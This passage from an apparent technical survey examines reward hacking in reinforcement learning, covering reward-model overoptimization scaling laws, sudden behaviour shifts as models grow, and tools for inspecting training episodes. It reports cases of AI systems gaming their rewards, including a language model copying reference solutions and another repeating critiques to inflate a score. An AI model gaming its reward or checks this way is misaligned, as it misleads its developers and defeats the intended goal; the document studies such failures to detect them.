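Stopping anywhere between a KL of 4 and 16 keeps at least 90 percent of the best gain. At a KL of 100, however, the policy is worse than before training, even though its reward curve would still have been rising.

Gao and colleagues point out that the formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, they found a slightly different form, d(a − bd). They chose this form using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

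The gap between the training reward and the gold score can widen while the gold score is still rising. Suppose the training reward equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high training reward then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises, on average, by half as much as the training reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to policies producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

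Larger reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and delays it. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the formula fitted these methods too, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

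Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, their theory limits the gain in gold score to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of gold scores and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the useful KL. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test the rule on a policy that training was changing.

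A gold model is also only a stand-in for people. It may miss the same flaws as the smaller models trained on its outputs, in which case experiments of this kind would understate the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case from the development of a full-scale language model in which the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning tasks. A helpfulness score can keep rising while reasoning gets worse if the reward model doesn't detect the decline.

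### Sudden shifts as capability grows

The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments declined smoothly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sharper changes with handwritten rewards. They built nine flawed training rewards in four simulated environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and four of those falls were sudden.

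| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | True reward fell | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic control | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
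| Pandemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers want short commutes, but the training reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Cars already on the motorway far outnumber those trying to join, so stopping raised the average speed even though it left passengers on the slip road stuck. Pan and colleagues call this kind of shift in behaviour a phase transition.

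Each point in their plots is a separately trained agent, so the plots show what happens as networks get larger, not that the true reward will suddenly drop within one run. In one Riverraid experiment the team varied training time instead, and the true reward rose with the training reward at first and then fell. The paper's summary nevertheless lists that training reward as harmless. In a traffic experiment they varied how precisely the agent could control its cars. More precise agents earned about the same training reward but less true reward, so a policy can be worse even when its training reward is unchanged.

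Checking that the two rewards are correlated would have been misleading. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes of each policy they examined and found that episodes with high training reward usually had high true reward too, even in several of the cases where the true reward fell. The correlation was weaker in trained policies than in early ones. It describes only the episodes a policy already produces, and training changes which episodes those are.

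More capable models do not always hack more. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between gold score and training reward was nearly the same. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better and also scored higher on the true reward. *Kevin* (2025), which describes training language models to write fast programs for graphics chips, reports that a small model that could not yet do the task often hacked by copying the reference solution it was supposed to replace. A model with 32 billion parameters still hacked, but less crudely, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones untouched.

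*Kevin*'s explanation is that when no honest attempt works, a hack may be the only attempt in its group that earns any reward. Under GRPO with pass-or-fail scoring, a hack that is the only success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.65. If five of the other seven were honest successes, the same hack would get only about 0.58. A stronger model can find cleverer exploits, but training may also reinforce them less because more of its honest attempts succeed. Which effect dominates depends on the task.

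Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies a trusted policy that behaves acceptably. A detector measures how far another policy's action choices differ from the trusted policy's at each step, and combines the differences over the episode into one anomaly score. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would give 50 percent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard ways of comparing probability distributions.

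| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and the best detector differed between tasks. The samples were also small: the first row uses seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, which make only 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost 5 percentage points. An unusual policy is not necessarily bad, since a better way of driving would also differ from the trusted policy.

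### A search agent that scored well and answered worse

Verma's book describes a language-model training run in which reward and the intended goal diverged. The agent has 4 billion parameters and answers questions by searching Wikipedia and reading the results. When it was rewarded only for correct answers, its performance plateaued below that of a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Verma also noticed that two versions of the agent could be equally accurate but behave very differently. One searched and used what it found, while the other answered from memory and would probably fail on facts it had not memorised.

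Verma therefore added terms for behaviour, giving a reward with five components:

| Component | Effect on reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | Adds | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Adds | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of searches and turns |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similarity between queries |
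| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed search commands |

The training reward was a weighted sum of five measures, so an agent could improve its score on the four that didn't measure correctness without answering correctly. At step 500, the training score was rising and average exact match on held-out questions was about 26.8 percent. By step 1000, the training score was about 0.50 and exact match had fallen to 19.9 percent. The agent scored about 88 percent on the grounding measure, which made it look diligent. Verma describes it as searching a lot, but in the same record it made about one query per question, which is what a penalty on searches would encourage.

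At step 1302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1416. Verma concluded that the structure of the reward had caused the collapses.

The book is imprecise about when reward and accuracy separated. In places it gives step 1302, although exact match had already dropped by step 1000. Step 1302 is better understood as when the run collapsed, which may have had a different cause from the earlier decline. The failed fix suggests that the length limit wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't prove that the reward was responsible. Verma later reran the ungated sum as a comparison, and that run didn't collapse, though its results were worse.

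How reliable the 6.9-point fall is depends on the number of test questions. The book's main results cover six benchmarks, and Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions from each. If each checkpoint answered its own random set of that size, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, which is larger than the fall. With 500 questions from each benchmark, the margin would be about 2 points.

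### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

B is the weighted sum of the four behavioural terms. When an answer is completely wrong, F1 is 0 and the behavioural terms count for nothing. Three made-up attempts show the effect:

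| Attempt | F1 | B | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but well behaved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partly right but untidy | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Right and well behaved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

Under the plain sum, the wrong answer scores higher than the partly right one. The gate reverses that order, so an agent can no longer make up for a wrong answer by collecting bonuses. But the gate also removes penalties, a drawback the book doesn't dwell on. A wrong answer with twenty pointless searches earns the same 0 as a wrong answer with one. Verma adds that the gate can't help on a task so hard that F1 is almost always 0.

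The evidence that the gate improved the agent is thin. Each comparison rests on single runs. Removing the gate gave worse results, and a gate with a fixed weight did worst among the structural variants Verma tried. The experiments that removed one behavioural term at a time were unfinished when the book appeared. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term around step 250, and the run without redundancy had not started. The scores the book credits to the gated agent don't strengthen it either, because they include 61.1 percent on TriviaQA and 33.3 percent on Natural Questions, the same figures an earlier chapter gives for a run that changed only the description of the search tool.

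Verma argues that the gate must be smooth, because a hard gate, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer is correct, would make the reward non-differentiable and the updates unstable. But policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. In the update formula, the return is just a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probabilities. Verma's reward comes from a program that reads the transcript as text, and no gradient could pass through that program anyway. The quantity that training increases is the average return,

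$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of episode τ under the current policy. Changing the parameters changes these probabilities gradually and leaves each episode's reward alone, so J is smooth even if R jumps.

A graded gate could still help when two inexact answers in a group are equally close to correct but only one draws on the retrieved passages. A hard gate that requires an exact match gives both the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal about grounding. A graded gate gives the grounded answer slightly more. The sigmoid contributes little to this, since it rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying B by F1 alone would have nearly the same effect. None of Verma's completed comparisons tests a hard gate against a smooth one, and a later chapter lists hard gating as the approach that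 worked for the search agent.

### Stopping early

If the intended goal improves before it gets worse, a team could stop training in time or limit how far the policy can move. The results from Gao and colleagues give these approaches some support. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score available at a given KL, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Because the peak is broad, a team need not stop at exactly the right step. In Verma's run, keeping the checkpoint from step 500 would have avoided both the fall in accuracy and the collapse.

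Each of those judgements relies on a held-out measure. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had gold scores, and Verma preferred step 500 because of the exact-match results. Bajaj describes a common case where nobody runs human evaluations during training and the reward curve looks healthy throughout. In the example with activities A and B, the right time to stop depends entirely on how the designers value B, which can't be learned from the training reward.

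Reusing a KL limit from an earlier run is risky because the KL at which the gain peaks is very sensitive to a and b. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 when b is 0.5, about 20 when b is 0.4, and about 3.8 when b is 0.6. A team that applied the limit of 20 from a run with b = 0.4 to a run with b = 0.6 would get only 38 percent of the best available gain, even though the two runs might differ only in the size of their reward models.

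KL is also a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling to get a similar result, so a KL limit that suits one would not suit the other. They also note that a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while KL stays low. Because of the sudden shifts Pan and colleagues found, a stopping point that is safe for a small network may not be safe for a larger one.

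Sometimes there is no good point to stop training. If a model is too weak to solve a task as intended, as with the small model in *Kevin*, the first attempts that earn any reward may be hacks. Stopping early then leaves a model that has learned very little, so the team needs a better starting model or a stricter scoring program.

Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes, using fresh judgements of its latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the formula gives

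$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that moved to a KL of 54.6 would gain nothing in a single round, but would gain about 2.6 over two rounds. These gains are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail when there are many short rounds. Each round would also require new judgements of what people prefer.

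## Tools that connect the curve to states and episodes

A held-out measure can show that a policy has got worse, but it seldom shows what the policy does instead. Finding out means looking at episodes, and there are usually far too many to watch. Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *ReLVis*, trained agents on six simple control tasks, which produced 51,501 episodes containing about 12 million time steps. Researchers have built tools to help people get from a reward curve to the few episodes worth watching.

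### From a point on the curve to an episode

The user picks a point or region on a plot, and the software retrieves episodes from that part of training. It shows their states, actions and rewards on the same time axis, so the user can point at a jump in reward and see what the agent saw and did at that step. For the CoastRunners boat, each jump would line up with a picture of the boat hitting a target in the lagoon.

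Saldanha and colleagues' tool, ReLVis, plots every episode by its number and reward, like a reward curve without the averaging, but draws each episode as a small squiggle instead of a dot. It makes the squiggle by compressing the agent's observation at each step to two numbers and joining the points in order. Episodes with similar squiggles tend to contain similar behaviour. Selecting a squiggle shows the episode's reward over time, a video, and a line plot for each state variable and action. The software hides squiggles that would overlap, so an unusual episode in a crowded part of the plot may not appear.

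One of the tasks was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Saldanha and colleagues found that successful agents did this with one swing or two, or held the pendulum up if it started there. The two-swing method emerged earlier in training. In another task, Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a steep hill, they compared a reward for reaching the goal with a reward for height. The two reward curves have different units, so comparing their levels would be meaningless, but the plots of actions could be compared. The agent rewarded for reaching the goal learned to reverse up the opposite hill first, while the agent rewarded for height mostly pushed forwards.

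ReLVis reads a log that the training program writes as it runs, so the user sees the same episodes that produced the curve. Other tools load a checkpoint and run it again. *A Comprehensive Workflow for Effective Imitation and Reinforcement Learning with Visual Analytics* (Metz, Schlegel and colleagues, 2022) describes RIVA, which opens regular checkpoints so users can see how an agent behaves at a given level of reward. Re-running a checkpoint saves storage and provides as many episodes as the user wants, but they are new episodes. If random exploration led the agent to an exploit during training, a new run without exploration may never reach it.

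Reading even a few episodes can reveal behaviour that the reward curve doesn't show. In the invented programming run, 30 of the later checkpoint's 90 rewarded attempts exploited a loophole. Reading ten of those 90 at random would give about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit. Rare exploits are much harder to find this way. If only 1 percent of attempts contain one, a reader needs to sample about 300 for a 95 percent chance of seeing any. Several tools therefore try to direct users to the episodes most worth inspecting.

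### Vizarel

*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University. In an earlier version, presented in *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020), users could retrieve an episode by its ID and choose a frame, and the state, action and reward views all moved to that frame. The later version runs a saved checkpoint for a chosen number of episodes and displays the results. Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider warn that the episodes need to cover enough of the possible states, since users cannot ask about situations the agent never reached.

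The process is quick for a small agent. Deshpande's (2020) master's thesis, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, gives timings for an agent about 35 percent of the way to mastering HalfCheetah. Running the episodes took two minutes, generating the views took 45 seconds, and loading them took five seconds.

Vizarel has seven main views. Several draw on the replay buffer, a store of past steps that algorithms such as DDPG reuse for training. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

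| View | What it shows | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State | Each state variable over an episode, with a picture of the scene | Matching numbers to what is happening |
| Action | The action at each step, or the probability of each action | Finding sudden changes in behaviour |
| Reward | The reward at each step | Finding which states earn reward |
| Replay buffer | Stored steps as dots on a flat map, with similar steps close together | Finding clusters and choosing steps to inspect |
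| Distribution | A histogram of actions or rewards for a selected group of dots | Checking whether the agent acts consistently in similar states |
| Tensor comparison | The values behind selected dots, with widely varying ones highlighted | Finding, for example, which joint moves differently |
| Trajectory | TD error at each step of an episode | Finding steps where the agent predicted reward badly |

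Each dot on the map represents a single step without its context. Selecting a dot shows the whole episode in the trajectory view, and pointing at a step there shows the picture of that moment.

The software shows the reward view beside the state view. If it has access to separate reward components, as it would for Verma's search agent, it can plot each one. Deshpande gives the example of a driving reward based on speed, collisions and distance from the best path. If a car earned most of its reward by driving fast away from that path, its speed component would be high and its path component poor, but the total reward would not show this difference.

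Deshpande and colleagues suggested that this view could help users design reward functions "immune to reward hacking". In a thesis a few months later, Deshpande suggested only that it could alert researchers to the problem. Neither publication gives an example, but the weaker claim is more plausible because component plots can reveal a conflict only between things the designers already score. CoastRunners had no component for progress round the course, so every plotted component would have looked fine. The picture of the boat in the state view would have revealed the problem.

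### Choosing what to inspect by TD error

A replay buffer can hold far more steps than anyone can examine, so Vizarel draws larger dots for steps with larger TD errors. They come from the critic, the name for the reward-predicting network that PPO and many other algorithms train alongside the policy. The TD error at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s) is the critic's prediction of discounted future reward from state s, $r_{t+1}$ is the next reward, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic predicts 10. If the agent earns 1 and the critic again predicts 10, the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If the agent stumbles, earns nothing and the prediction drops to 2, the error is 0 + 1.8 − 10 = −8.2, so the stumble would get a larger dot than the uneventful step.

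Deshpande and colleagues demonstrate this on a DDPG agent trained to run in HalfCheetah. The user opens the replay buffer map and sees that TD error varies widely. Selecting a dot brings up its episode, where the trajectory view shows when the error jumps. The user can then look at the cheetah's posture at those moments and search for recurring action sequences. If the agent's actions or rewards vary a lot across similar states, they suggest trying methods that reduce variance.

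They suspect from the high variance in TD error that the critic overestimates future reward, a known weakness of DDPG. The policy learns to choose actions the critic rates highly, so it tends to find ones the critic overrates. They recommend switching to an algorithm that reduces this bias, then retraining.

The walkthrough ends with that suspicion. It includes neither a retrained agent nor a comparison of the critic's predictions with the returns the agent went on to earn, which would be a more direct check. Overestimation may barely change the TD error. If the critic overestimates every state by 100 and γ is 0.99, each TD error changes by only 99 − 100 = −1. Large TD errors can also be harmless. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best possible prediction is 5, which is wrong by 5 every time.

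The bigger limitation for finding reward hacking is that TD error measures surprise. With γ at 0.9, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a discounted future reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A critic that has learned this value makes no error, whether the points come from racing or from circling a lagoon. Once an exploit is routine, its steps would be among the smallest dots on the map. TD error should be more useful when an agent first discovers an exploit, because the reward then exceeds the prediction. Vizarel also rescales the errors within each set of samples, so the largest error always gets the biggest dot and users cannot compare dot sizes between checkpoints.

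### RLInspect

Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) begin *RLInspect* with the problem that reward can seem to rise while performance falls. Their tool gathers data during training and produces a page of interactive plots from four modules.

The state module draws a flat map of the states the agent has visited. It compares states visited during exploration with those visited while following the policy. It also compares states used in training updates with those that were not. The network module plots the distributions of weights, biases and gradients. The action module tracks decisions on a fixed set of states, including how often the chosen actions change between updates. The reward module plots averages and two measures of spread.

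Action confidence is high when the policy strongly prefers one action:

$$\text{confidence}(s) = 1 + \sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\log_{n} p(a\mid s), \qquad p(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here n is the number of possible actions, and Q(s,a) is the predicted future reward for taking action a in state s. The second formula, a softmax, turns those predictions into action probabilities. Confidence is 0 when all actions are equally likely and 1 when one action has probability 1. Policy divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action probabilities before and after an update, so it is 0 when the update leaves them unchanged.

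The reward module's measures are volatility, which is the standard deviation of reward, and what Kalra and colleagues call the risk-reward ratio:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r])^2\big]}, \qquad CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where μ is the mean reward. The ratio depends on where the designers set zero. If returns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 10 points to every return halves it to 0.25, although the agent behaves exactly as before. The module also removes outliers before it calculates anything. This steadies the averages, but it may discard the very episodes that someone looking for a rare exploit or a rare disaster needs to see.

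The demonstration uses CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. From about episode 650, action confidence fell, the chosen actions changed more between updates, and policy divergence rose. Rewards also became more volatile over roughly the same period. Between episodes 666 and 672, the gradients were almost zero. Kalra and colleagues conclude that these vanishing gradients caused the drop in performance.

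The timing does not support that conclusion, because the trouble began about 16 episodes before the gradients vanished. Tiny gradients would also tend to keep the policy from changing, but the rising divergence showed that it was changing. The plots help show when the run went wrong, but the cause is still unknown.

Kalra and colleagues also argue that confidence should approach 1 as training converges, because each update raises the value of the best action and so makes the policy more certain. But updates shrink as the predictions settle, which their own argument about action convergence assumes, and the softmax of the settled values may not put nearly all the probability on one action. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 and confidence is only 0.16. Multiplying every reward by 5 widens the gap to 5 and raises confidence to 0.94, although the best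 policy is unchanged.

CartPole is a more extreme case. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. Suppose a perfect agent can balance the pole indefinitely, even after one push in the wrong direction. With γ at 0.99, both actions are worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so confidence is 0. Low confidence could therefore mean that the agent is undecided, that the choice hardly matters, or that the rewards are small.

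The example also does not show reward rising while performance falls. In CartPole, the training reward and the intended goal are almost the same thing, and all the signals, including reward volatility, worsened together. RLInspect added detail about a problem that was already visible in the reward. It might add much less if an agent had settled into an exploit. The boat in the lagoon, for example, could have high action confidence, low policy divergence and steady returns.

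### Linking other kinds of record

The earlier *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) linked statistics for a whole training run to short patterns in an agent's play. The agent learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at rows of bricks worth 1, 4 or 7 points each, depending on the row. DQNViz stores each episode as a string of actions and a string of rewards, which users can search like text. For example, five or more 7s with only 0s between them mark a stretch in which the ball kept hitting the top rows, and repeated switches between right and left show the paddle jittering. Users can then replay the video of any matching stretch.

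These searches led to a change in training. The agent had been taking a random action 5 percent of the time in order to explore. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of these actions broke up useless repetition, while others interrupted a deliberate move and lost a life. They tried a rule that took a random action only when a search detected repetition. The results are averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps:

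| When the agent acts at random | Random actions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the time | 1,269 | 4,199 |
| 2 percent of the time | 492 | 3,781 |
| When it repeats itself | 503 | 4,899 |

The comparison with the 2 percent rate is the most informative because the two agents took almost the same number of random actions, so the gain of about 30 percent probably came from better timing. But the gain is in game score, so it shows that the tool helped raise reward, not that it helped expose a flaw in the reward.

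*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) links an agent's memory to what it saw and did. The agent moved through a 3D maze from the game Doom, collecting four items in a fixed order. Its memory was a list of 128 numbers that it updated at every step. DRLViz displays this memory as a coloured timeline. Selecting part of the timeline shows the agent's camera image, its position on a map, the probability of each action, and measures such as whether an item was in view.

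An expert using DRLViz noticed that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed it stuck in a dead end, and it later went back into the same one, which suggested that its memory had not recorded the place. The reward curve would not have revealed this. The agent gained 0.5 for each correct item and lost 0.0001 for each step, so 15 wasted steps lowered a possible return of nearly 2 by only 0.0015.

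*Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2017) describes MDPVIS, a tool that links the spread of outcomes to individual episodes and to the simulator's settings. For each variable, it shows a histogram at one time step and a shaded band for the range of values over time. Selecting part of either chart filters all the others. When few episodes remain, the bands become separate lines, and clicking one shows pictures from the simulator. Users can also change the reward weights and retrain the policy from the same screen.

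Showing the full range of outcomes exposed a bug in RLPy, a library of standard test environments. McGregor and colleagues had set the random noise in its Mountain Car task to 0.2, but the episodes showed no variation because a capitalisation mistake had stopped the setting from taking effect. A plot of the average would have looked normal because it doesn't show how much episodes vary.

The main application of MDPVIS was a wildfire simulator, in which a policy decides whether to fight each fire. Letting every fire burn earned more reward than fighting them all. Filtering for the largest fires showed that they led to rapid regrowth, which raised the permitted timber harvest because the simulator based it on how fast trees were growing. This looked like a flaw in the reward, but after using MDPVIS with other simulators of federal land, the team concluded that the preference for letting fires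 burn reflected real trade-offs. MDPVIS could help trace where the reward came from, but the team needed knowledge of forestry to judge whether the policy was a mistake.

### Browsing a language model's attempts

For a language model, the equivalent of replaying a video is reading the prompt, the answer and any tool calls alongside the score. Hugging Face's GRPO software can log a table of sampled prompts and answers with their rewards. The open-source training framework verl can save the prompts, answers and scores from each step to a file. A user who sees a jump in the reward curve can then filter by step and score and read what the model wrote.

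*UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) connects the curve to individual tokens. Practitioners monitor training with tools such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, but Cho and colleagues argue that the many metrics make it difficult to see how an algorithm produces its updates. UNIPO arranges metrics such as reward, response length and KL divergence in rings, with training steps running around the circle. Clicking on a step shows its prompts and groups of answers. The next update will make green tokens more likely and pink tokens less likely. Clicking on a token shows the formula behind its colour, filled in with the actual numbers.

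In one example, from step 242 of a 1,249-step GRPO run on maths problems, every answer to a simple question was correct. A student might expect green tokens, but they are all white because the group's scores don't differ. UNIPO is useful for explaining this sort of result. It is designed to teach people how algorithms work and help them compare algorithms, and it doesn't check whether a rewarded answer is what the designers wanted.

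UNIPO works from logs, so it can display only what the training program saved. Cho and colleagues report that logging every token added less than 1 percent to their running time with a 1-billion-parameter model, and they suggest saving only representative steps or samples in large runs. That is sensible, but it makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If a program saves eight random attempts per step and 1 percent of attempts contain an exploit, the saved attempts will include no exploit for about 92 percent of steps.

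TD error can't be used to choose which attempts to read in a GRPO run, because GRPO has no critic. Sorting attempts by advantage is a possible substitute. A hack that is the only success in its group would rank near the top. But once every attempt in a group uses the hack, those attempts no longer rank near the top, even though the hack is taking over. Like TD error, advantage is therefore most useful while behaviour is changing. Reading a random sample of high-reward attempts avoids this problem but requires more reading, some of which teams can give to another model.

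### How well the tools have been tested

In a survey in Deshpande's thesis, reinforcement learning users rated, from 0 to 10, whether they thought Vizarel would help them with three tasks. The average ratings were 7.5 for finding bugs, 7.0 for finding improvements and 8.0 for judging whether an algorithm was working as intended. One comment was that Vizarel could show the effects of changing the weights in a reward function. Respondents also wanted a way to search and filter the replay buffer.

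Deshpande calls the results preliminary and does not give the number of respondents, so all three averages could have come from just two people. The questions also asked for a prediction, so the ratings show how promising the tool looked, not whether anyone found a bug with it. Deshpande left debugging test scenarios and a comparison with existing tools to future work.

The DRLViz study observed only three experts using the tool. Each explored the data for 35 minutes after a short demonstration. One had designed the agent and its task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz. Jaunet and colleagues present the experts' findings as hypotheses to test by other means, and this caution is necessary. One expert thought that a number in the agent's memory recorded whether it had seen the green armour, but had to revise this explanation because the same number also responded to red armour in other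 episodes.

| Tool | Who used it in the evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MDPVIS | Its developers, including forestry experts | Real bugs in two simulators |
| DQNViz | Its developers and deep learning experts | A training change that raised the game score |
| DRLViz | Three experts, one of them a collaborator | Hypotheses about the agent's memory |
| Vizarel | An unstated number of survey respondents | Opinions about its likely usefulness |
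| ReLVis | Its developers | Descriptions of behaviour in three tasks |
| RIVA | Its developers and an expert on fish schools | One application, without a user study |
| RLInspect | Its developers | One CartPole example |
| UNIPO | Imaginary users in two scenarios | Illustrations of how it might help |

MDPVIS has the strongest evidence that it helps find faults, because the bugs found with it had not been planted. McGregor and colleagues still call their wildfire study anecdotal, and the forestry experts in it were co-authors. Nobody can know how many bugs they missed.

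None of these evaluations measured how often users found a flaw deliberately planted in a reward. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by training some agents on a sound reward and others on one with a loophole, then giving half the participants a tool and the other half only reward curves and videos. Counting missed loopholes, false alarms and time taken would show whether the tool helped. The comparison would include videos because a short clip, such as one of the CoastRunners boat, might be enough to reveal the flaw.

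## Splitting the reward and recording behaviour

Much of the time spent replaying episodes goes on recovering facts that the training software could have stored. The software can save each reward component separately and record what the agent did in each episode. Researchers can also find out what a reward favours by comparing the scores of outputs that differ mainly in one feature.

### Plotting the components

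Vizarel plots reward components within one episode, and the same split works for a whole training run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run in which it exposed a problem. The researchers were training a language model to judge answers and write critiques of them. An outcome reward scored the judgement, and a process reward scored how closely the critiques matched ones written by people. Late in training, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model had learned to repeat the same critique many times. A plot of the total could have hidden the fall. The researchers then changed the instructions for scoring similarity so that the scorer checked for repeated arguments first.

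A component's weight is a poor guide to how much it affects training. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and scores 0 or 1, while a bonus for detail has a weight of 0.1 and scores from 0 to 50. A correct answer with 10 points for detail earns 1 + 1 = 2, and a wrong answer with 40 points earns 0 + 4 = 4. If GRPO compares these two attempts, it makes the wrong answer more likely.

Verma therefore recommends checking what each component contributes in practice. For GRPO, a useful figure is the component's weight multiplied by its spread within a group, since only differences within a group affect the update. Rescaling all the components to the same spread, which made correctness count for no more than avoiding repeated searches, did worse in Verma's runs.

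### Tracing a choice to a component

Component plots show what an agent earned but not why it chose one action over another. To explain choices, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had the agent learn a separate prediction for each component. Write $Q_c(s,a)$ for the discounted reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Because the total reward is the sum of its components, the total prediction is the sum of theirs, and the difference between two actions splits in the same way:

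$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a spacecraft is descending towards a landing pad and can either fire its main engine or do nothing. With invented predictions, the comparison might look like this:

| Component | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing safely | 58 | 55 | +3 |
| Low speed | −4 | −13 | +9 |
| Closeness to the pad | 6 | 8 | −2 |
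| Fuel | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | +6 |

The agent fires the engine because that action's total is 6 points higher than the total for doing nothing. Firing would still be 3 points better without the landing component, but it would be 3 points worse without the speed component, so the choice depends on the speed component.

A reward with ten components produces a long list of differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 2 + 4 = 6, and find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Speed alone is enough, since its advantage of 9 is greater than 6. They also list the fewest disadvantages that make every advantage in that set necessary, here just the fuel cost.

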